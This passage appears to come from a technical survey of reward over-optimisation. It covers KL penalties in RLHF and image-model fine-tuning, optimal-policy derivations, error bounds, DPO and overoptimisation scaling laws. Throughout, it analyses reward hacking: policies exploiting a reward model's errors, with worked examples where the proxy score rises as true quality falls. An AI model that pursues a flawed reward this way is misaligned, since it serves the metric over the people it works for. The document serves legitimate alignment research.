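Developers can stop training early, before the images deteriorate, or add a KL penalty. With LoRA they can also weaken the changes after training. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix and $BA$ is the learned change, the layer computes

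$$h = W_0 z + \lambda BA z$$

where $z$ is the layer's input. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the fully trained model, and setting it to 0 restores the original. Values in between produce images that change gradually from the original model's style to the trained model's.

Clark and colleagues tested all three restraints by training on HPSv2 and scoring the images with PickScore. Reducing $\lambda$ worked best. Like early stopping, it requires only one training run, whereas each KL weight requires a new run.

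The test may understate what a KL penalty can do, because the researchers computed the penalty only at the last denoising step. Their analysis showed that the trained weights have to act over at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images substantially, so the penalty left out much of the change. PickScore is itself a reward model, built from the same kind of network as HPSv2, and may share some of HPSv2's errors.

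Other remedies did little. Randomly disabling 95% of the connections in the aesthetic predictor didn't prevent collapse. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch produced more variety, but some of the images were too heavily stylised.

A reverse test gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement was specific to one reward model. Training through the last step on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, while training on PickScore raised the same score by 0.018, about a quarter as much. So some of the improvement transferred. The rest includes both exploited errors and real differences in what the two reward models measure.

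### A pathwise gradient with a KL penalty

Kang and colleagues designed their method, SQDF, to use the reward model's derivative without backpropagating through a long chain of steps. The program generates images and stores the partly finished versions, $x_t$. It later picks one and takes a single denoising step with the current model. A separate network, known as a consistency model, then predicts the finished image from $x_{t-1}$, and the reward model scores the prediction. The gradient passes back through the prediction and the single denoising step. The loss to minimise is

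$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_\phi\big(f(x_{t-1})\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the consistency model, $\alpha$ is the KL weight, and $p_\theta$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the current and original models' distributions for one step. The predicted score is used in place of the soft Q-function, which is the expected reward after a given step minus future KL penalties.

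The discount $\gamma$ reduces the influence of early steps, when the image is mostly noise and the prediction is least reliable. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward at the first of 50 steps has 0.6% of the weight it has at the last. The loss doesn't discount the KL penalty, so the penalty is far stronger relative to the reward at early steps. In tests without the discount, the aesthetic score eventually rose higher, but the images matched their prompts less well and varied less.

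The researchers also applied SQDF and DRaFT to SDXL, a larger image generator. ImageReward, a reward model of human preferences that neither method trained on, gives higher scores to images that suit the prompt.

| SDXL model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DRaFT | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| SQDF | 7.86 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

SQDF reached a higher aesthetic score than DRaFT and kept more of the original model's diversity, although it lost about a fifth of it. DRaFT had no KL penalty in this test, so Kang and colleagues also added one to DRaFT and DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and varied the penalty weights. SQDF gave the best combination of reward, match to the prompt and diversity in most cases.

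That result suggests that the method's design matters as well as whether it includes a penalty. But the comparison wasn't made at equal divergence. The researchers set DRaFT's default KL weight to 0.04 so that its penalty would have the same expected size as SQDF's, which had a weight of 2. They don't report how far each model actually moved.

### Equal reward with different restraints

Liu and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the two versions ended with almost the same reward. Two of the three rewards were automatic checks. GenEval tests whether an image has the right objects, colours and positions, and the text task compares the lettering in an image with the requested words. The third was PickScore. Neither ImageReward nor the automatic quality rating DeQA was part of any reward.

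| Training | Reward reached | Image quality | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

On GenEval, training without the penalty lowered image quality by nearly a third, while training with it reached the same reward and left quality almost unchanged. The penalty required longer training, so its effect differed from that of stopping early. On PickScore, the quality ratings hardly differed, probably because the measures overlap with the reward, but the images collapsed to a single style without the penalty. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues occasionally saw the model exploit the reward.

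Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, argue that the usual KL penalty restrains the wrong thing. In practice it penalises changes in the velocity at each step, even if the finished images stay the same. They keep that penalty but add a bonus or deduction that depends on the finished images. In one version, image $x$ receives

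$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\|x-x'\|^b\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\|x-y\|^b\big]$$

where $b$ is between 0 and 2. This is its average distance from the current model's images minus its average distance from the original model's images. Suppose $b = 1$ and an image is at distance 1 from the current model's other images and 8 from the original model's. It receives −7. An image at distances 6 and 7 receives only −1, so training favours the less typical image.

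The researchers call this version DFR-MMD. DFR-FD compares the means and covariances of image features, and DFR-DS rewards images that look different from one another. All three add to RAM, a recent training method that uses only the reward's value. Passaro and colleagues compared them at the first checkpoint where each reached the same reward, with three runs per setting. Drift measures how far the image features have moved from those of the original model.

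| Training | GenEval drift | GenEval diversity | Text drift | Text diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM, KL penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| DFR-MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| DFR-FD | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| DFR-DS | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Every trained model reached a reward of 0.96. The RAM row uses the KL weight that gave the least drift. DFR-MMD is the cleanest test because it compares images without an outside network, whereas DFR-DS trains on a measure closely related to the diversity measure. DFR-MMD reduced drift by 8% on GenEval and 9% on text, but it still lost about a third of the original model's diversity on GenEval.

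Changing the ordinary KL weight had a larger effect on the text task. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowered drift from 219 to 137 and increased diversity from 0.128 to 0.192 at the same reward, though training took about twice as long. On GenEval, a weight of 4 kept the model from reaching even 0.95. These experiments use automatic checks as rewards, so they don't show how the added term would work with a reward model trained on human preferences.

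### The gradient or the restraint

These experiments give stronger evidence that the restraint affects exploitation than that the gradient does. Liu and colleagues changed only the restraint and found large differences in image quality at almost equal reward. Passaro and colleagues found large differences in drift when they changed only the KL weight. No experiment here changes only the gradient while holding the reward and the divergence equal.

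The closest comparison is another test by Kang and colleagues, in which the aesthetic predictor serves as a gold reward model. Training could use its scores for 15,360 images. SQDF and SEIKO, an earlier pathwise method, trained a new reward model on those scores and followed its derivative, while PPO trained on the scores directly. All three methods had a KL penalty. The table shows averages over three runs. For SQDF and SEIKO, it shows the versions that used the same estimate of the new reward model's uncertainty.

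| Method | Gradient | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Score function | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO | Pathwise | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF | Pathwise | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

SEIKO and SQDF both follow a learned reward model's derivative and reached nearly the same aesthetic score, but SEIKO's images matched their prompts far less well. Knowing that a method is pathwise therefore doesn't help much in predicting how badly it will exploit a reward. PPO also did poorly on ImageReward despite its lower aesthetic score, although its results varied widely between runs.

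SQDF used a KL weight of 1 and SEIKO used 0.01, which fits the view that the KL penalty matters most. But SEIKO also backpropagated through up to 50 steps and had no consistency model, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The gradient may also have its own effect when divergence is equal.

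## What the KL penalty does to the objective

In the image experiments, a KL penalty could preserve quality at almost the same reward. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much the penalty limits the probability of a response that the reward model overrates.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt $x$, the penalised objective is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

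To find the policy that maximises it, multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of this policy:

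$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Ziegler and colleagues stated this solution in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues give a full derivation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the solution as the reference policy tilted towards high-reward responses, and PPO as one way to approximate it. A real network can only approximate the optimum because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

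The effect of $\beta$ is easiest to see in the odds between two responses, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r_\phi(x,a) - r_\phi(x,b))/\beta}$$

A 5-point advantage multiplies the odds by 148 when $\beta$ is 1 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.5. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change these odds, so it doesn't matter that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the scores' level undetermined. Doubling every score, however, has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

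If the reference policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, the optimal policy does too, however high the score. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that the KL divergence becomes infinite if a policy gives such a response any probability. But a language model's softmax normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so the penalty on rare responses is finite and a high enough score can outweigh it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score advantage of 1.4 points is enough to offset odds of a million to one under the reference policy.

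### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. One is dull, one is good, and one is bad but gets a very high score from the reward model.

| | Dull | Good | Overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The formula gives the optimal policy for each value of $\beta$:

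| Policy | Dull | Good | Overrated | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.327 | 0.592 | 0.081 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.861 | 4.42 | −4.19 | 5.60 |

A strong penalty mainly shifts probability from the dull response to the good one, which raises the true reward. The true reward peaks when $\beta$ is close to 2. As the penalty weakens, the factor $e^{5/\beta}$ for the overrated response grows much faster than the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ for the good one. Once $\beta$ is below about 1.24, the optimal policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The proxy reward rises throughout, so tracking it would not reveal the decline.

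Each row gives the exact optimum, so a better training algorithm would not improve the result in the last row. The result would improve if the reference policy produced the overrated response less often. If that response had a reference probability of one in a million, with the probability it lost added to the good response, the optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ would have a mean true reward of 0.80. A safe value of $\beta$ therefore depends on how often the reference policy produces the responses that the reward model overrates, and developers don't know that frequency.

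### Penalised training as Bayesian inference

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then normalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the optimal policy as the posterior.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two responses, and a classifier gives them a 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of being inoffensive. Let the reward be the logarithm of that chance. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which by Bayes' rule are their probabilities under the reference policy, conditional on the output being inoffensive. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as if two independent classifiers had given the same chances.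 In the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller update from the reference policy.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that the penalty guards against a faulty reward model but would also be useful with one that matched people's preferences perfectly. Without the penalty, the optimal policy would produce only the highest-scoring response, and developers rarely want a model that can write only one thing. With it, the goal becomes finding the best distribution over responses.

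They also argue that the penalty, not reinforcement learning, explains the method's success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty makes language models degenerate. Other methods that train a policy to match a target distribution work about as well, even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. One of these, Generative Distributional Control, minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which averages over the target's responses instead of the policy's.

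That is a good argument that reinforcement learning isn't essential, but a policy can match the target and still be bad. The last row of the three-response table is an exact Bayesian posterior, and its true reward is terrible because the evidence was wrong. Korbak and colleagues distinguish defining the wrong target from failing to reach it, and acknowledge that policies can exploit a reward model's errors. The Bayesian reading is also little help in choosing $\beta$.

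### How much error a given divergence allows

People often explain the KL penalty by saying that it keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable. A bound on the reward model's error makes this precise. Let the error be the proxy reward minus the true reward,

$$e(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$$

and let $K$ be the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. The bound assumes that the error is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which means roughly that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a normal distribution. Formally, there is a scale $\sigma$ such that, for every number $\lambda$,

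$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(e - \bar e)}\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean error under the reference policy. A normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this exactly.

The bound follows from the solution above. No policy can push the penalised objective above $\beta \log Z$, and this holds for any function in the place of the reward. Setting $\beta$ to 1 and using $\lambda(e - \bar e)$ as the reward, with $\lambda$ positive, gives

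$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \bar e\big) - K \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda(e - \bar e)}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Adding $K$ to both sides and dividing by $\lambda$ limits the rise in the mean error to $K/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. This limit is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

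At 10 nats, the mean error can rise by at most 4.5 times $\sigma$. Quadrupling the divergence doubles the limit. Since the true reward is the proxy reward minus the error, a policy whose proxy reward has risen by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ must be better than the reference policy. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and the divergence is 10 nats, the error can account for at most 2.24 points, so a proxy gain of 3 points guarantees a true gain of at least 0.76.

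The bound holds for any policy with a finite KL divergence, whichever gradient was used to train it. It cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because a policy that exploits normally distributed errors as efficiently as possible reaches it exactly.

$\sigma$ is hard to measure. In the three-response example, the error is 10 for the overrated response and 0 for the others. Its standard deviation under the reference policy is only 0.32, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the condition is 2.69, because one rare error is so large. At $\beta = 0.5$, the mean error rises by 8.6, just under the limit of 9.0. Using the standard deviation in place of $\sigma$ would give a limit of only 1.1. Checking 500 samples from the reference policy might not help either, since 61% of such checks would miss the overrated response and find no error.

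*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies the same inequality to the reward itself. If $\sigma$ is the scale of the scores under the reference policy, no algorithm can raise the mean score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Korbak and colleagues had noted that the mean reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, which their Bayesian account couldn't explain. The bound grows in the same way, but an upper limit doesn't explain why the reward reached in training should too.

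When the tails are somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's, Mroueh adds a term proportional to $K$, so the limit grows faster. With much heavier tails, a policy can produce large errors even when its divergence is small. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the square-root bound for a divergence averaged over prompts. That average can be small even if the policy has changed a lot on a few prompts.

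The penalty limits $K$ but doesn't change $\sigma$, so *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge" and recommends improving the reward instead. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards use no explicit KL penalty. A rule that checks answers can still be wrong, but it doesn't make the unpredictable errors that a neural network makes on unfamiliar text.

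### Ziegler's penalty

PPO needs a reward for each sampled response, so Ziegler and colleagues built the penalty into the reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's samples, equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If training has made a response 22,000 times more probable, the logarithm is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the response then loses 1 point. A response that has become less probable gains points.

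This reward depends on the policy's weights, whereas the usual policy gradient assumes that the reward doesn't. Differentiating the reward too adds the term $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), uses this to show that the ordinary policy gradient is still correct, so a training program can treat $R$ as a constant when computing the gradient.

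Splitting the logarithm separates two effects:

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The middle term rewards text that is likely under the original model, which keeps the output coherent. The last term is an entropy bonus, which rewards responses that are unlikely under the current policy and so keeps the output varied.

In the 2019 sentiment experiment, PPO with neither the KL penalty nor an entropy bonus produced gibberish, so reinforcement learning alone did not keep the text coherent. Adding only the entropy bonus did not help.

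The entropy bonus had a target of 30 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 10 trillion continuations. The bonus alone couldn't keep the text fluent, because the optimal policy for a reward plus an entropy bonus is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This is the KL-penalised solution when the reference policy gives every string of tokens equal probability, and almost all such strings are gibberish.

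The formula also explains what happened when a bug reversed the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Training therefore moved the model towards a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours text with low scores but still requires it to be likely under the original model.

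### Setting the strength of the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust $\beta$:

$$u_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,u_t)$$

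If the target is 10 nats and the policy's divergence is 11, $\beta$ rises by 1%. Clipping limits each adjustment to 2%, so $\beta$ takes at least 35 steps to double. A target works much like a fixed limit on the divergence. The optimal policy under such a limit has the same form as before, with $\beta$ set so that the divergence equals the limit.

For summarisation they kept $\beta$ fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Penalties this small could let the policy move far from the reference policy. If the scores followed a normal distribution with variance 1 under the reference policy, the optimal policy would have a divergence of $1/(2\beta^2)$, which is 50 nats for the news articles and about 560 for the Reddit posts. Real scores are unlikely to stay normal so far from the average, but the calculation suggests that the limited training, as well as the penalty, may have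 kept these policies close to the original model.

### Reaching the optimum without reinforcement learning

The solution is a distribution that we can approximate without PPO. The simplest way is to draw many responses from the reference policy, weight each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and pick one at random in proportion to its weight. If the reward only rules out certain responses, such as those containing swearing, this amounts to discarding them and drawing again.

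Ziegler and colleagues used reweighted samples to estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence in a sentiment task with a 124-million-parameter model. After two million continuations, PPO was still well short of this optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate was impractical at large divergences because the number of samples it needs grows roughly as $e^{K}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence, from about 270 at 5.6 nats to 22,000 at 10 nats.

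*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the equivalence with Bayesian inference to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents, by sampling instead of changing their weights.

Best-of-n sampling is a cruder approximation that doesn't use $\beta$ at all. Its divergence depends almost entirely on n. Let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that a given response outscores. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and so

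$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when the scores are continuous and an upper bound when responses can tie. For rewards with a fixed range, he also bounds the difference between best-of-n sampling and the optimal policy, but this bound contains a factor that grows quickly as the penalty weakens.

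In the three-response example, the best of 16 samples has a mean proxy reward of 1.06, slightly above the 1.00 that the optimal policy reaches at $\beta = 1$. Its mean true reward is 0.90, compared with 0.19 for the optimal policy. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the overrated response is no more likely to be chosen when it leads by 4 points than when it leads by 0.1. The penalised optimum reaches a given proxy reward with the least possible divergence, and here it does so by relying heavily on the reward model's mistake. Best-of-n sampling isn't safe either, since with 1,000 samples the mean true reward is −2.8.

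### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues use the solution in reverse. Any reward function determines an optimal policy, so a policy also determines the reward function for which it is optimal, apart from a constant for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ covers every possible response and is too large to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains measures how far training has shifted the odds between the preferred and the rejected response:

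$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, which becomes the average of $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$ over the comparisons.

Developers can minimise this loss with ordinary backpropagation on the recorded comparisons. They don't need to sample from the policy during training, so the discreteness of text isn't a problem. The loss still depends on the reference policy and $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one raises the predicted chance of the annotator's choice only from 50% to 53%.

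In a test on film reviews where the true reward was known, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the true reward. Both methods had the same KL-penalised objective, so the difference came from how well each one optimised it.

DPO matches the penalised solution exactly only if the policy can represent any distribution and the comparisons determine the reward for every response. In practice the comparisons cover few responses, and DPO fits the policy to them just as the older method fits a reward model. If annotators systematically prefer the wrong response, DPO directly trains the policy to make that response more probable.

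## How far optimisation can go before the true reward falls

The square-root bound limits how much the average error can grow at a given KL divergence, but it doesn't give the point at which a real policy starts getting worse. Researchers can find that point only by comparing the proxy reward with people's judgements, or a stand-in for them, as optimisation proceeds.

### Summaries that got worse

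Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The method worked well in normal use. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

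The researchers then trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, annotators preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the annotators' preference for them fell as the predicted preference rose.

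The published examples of failure come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the original model. For a 48-token summary, that averages 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times more probable than under the original model. One summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of unrelated posts share misspellings such as "thoghtwise", and most end with a plea for help. Unlike the gibberish from the 2019 sentiment experiment, the summaries still convey the gist of each post.

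The bad summaries are also long, which fits a known fault in the team's reward models. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the shorter version the higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

The failure would have been hard to predict from ordinary accuracy figures. The same reward model agreed with annotators on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the model before reinforcement learning and 62.3% of pairs from a normally trained policy. But annotators' agreement with one another fell further, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the later summaries may have been harder to tell apart.

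### A measurable stand-in for people

Paying annotators to judge many points along such a curve is expensive. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

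They set the initial policy's average gold score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

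Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

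Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n sampling it is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning it is at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The paper gives its constants only in graphs, so the values here are illustrative. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = 4.48$, a divergence of 20 nats, with a gain of 0.90. Reducing $\beta$ by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to 35 nats and raises the gain to 1.07. Under reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit reward models of every size, and larger ones had a smaller $\beta$. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more optimisation.

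The shape of each curve relative to its peak doesn't depend on the constants. The table shows how much of the maximum gain a developer gets by stopping too early or too late.

| Divergence relative to the peak | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

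According to these formulas, misjudging the best divergence by a factor of two loses less than a fifth of the gain. For larger mistakes, overshooting loses much more than undershooting. The gain from reinforcement learning disappears at 7.4 times the best divergence, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one it started from.

Normally distributed noise, as in the example of the 1,000 candidates, can't explain the fall in true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

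Training the reward model on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, because it started from a higher gold reward. The larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster, as its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

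These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers, one about a tornado highest among 100, and one about a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so it makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but does not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and people's judgements.

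*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced the pattern with Pythia models and a public gold reward model, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models. With best-of-n sampling, the researchers could not draw enough samples to optimise further, so the decline was hard to see until they made 25% of the labels wrong.

### Divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods

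Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the initial policy than best-of-n sampling did to reach the same gold reward, and it also diverged further before the gold reward fell. In PPO without a penalty, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling it grows only with the logarithm of n.

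The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward. At first, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges rated summaries from PPO and best-of-n sampling about equally good at the same average proxy reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from the original model.

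A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting the proxy or true reward. Its behaviour can also change substantially with little added divergence. Comparing score-function and pathwise gradients at equal divergence could therefore be misleading if one causes more change unrelated to the reward. A better test would measure the true reward both at equal divergence and at equal proxy reward.

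### What the penalty changed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using KL penalties of different strengths. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold reward much as stopping early would.

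In these runs the penalty only limited how far the policy moved, which is evidence against the idea that it guides the policy towards better responses. That limit is still useful in a long run that nobody stops in time, provided the penalty is strong enough to hold the policy near or before the peak. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the related point that confining the policy to a smaller region still leaves it maximising a faulty proxy.

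This result can be consistent with the Flow-GRPO image experiments, in which a KL penalty preserved image quality at almost the same reward. Those experiments compared models at equal reward, while the OpenAI team compared them at equal divergence. If a penalty gives more proxy reward per nat of divergence, the penalised policy reaches a given proxy reward at a smaller divergence. This means a higher gold reward past the peak, but a lower one before it. The penalty could therefore help at equal reward without helping at equal divergence.

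The OpenAI test used only one policy size and one reward model size, and the researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO itself also restrains each update, which slowed the growth of the divergence. This restraint appeared to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers don't know why.

A later experiment suggests that the way a policy reaches a given target also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy. Suppose every round of training reaches its exact optimum. After $k$ rounds with a penalty weight of $\beta$, the policy is proportional to

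$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

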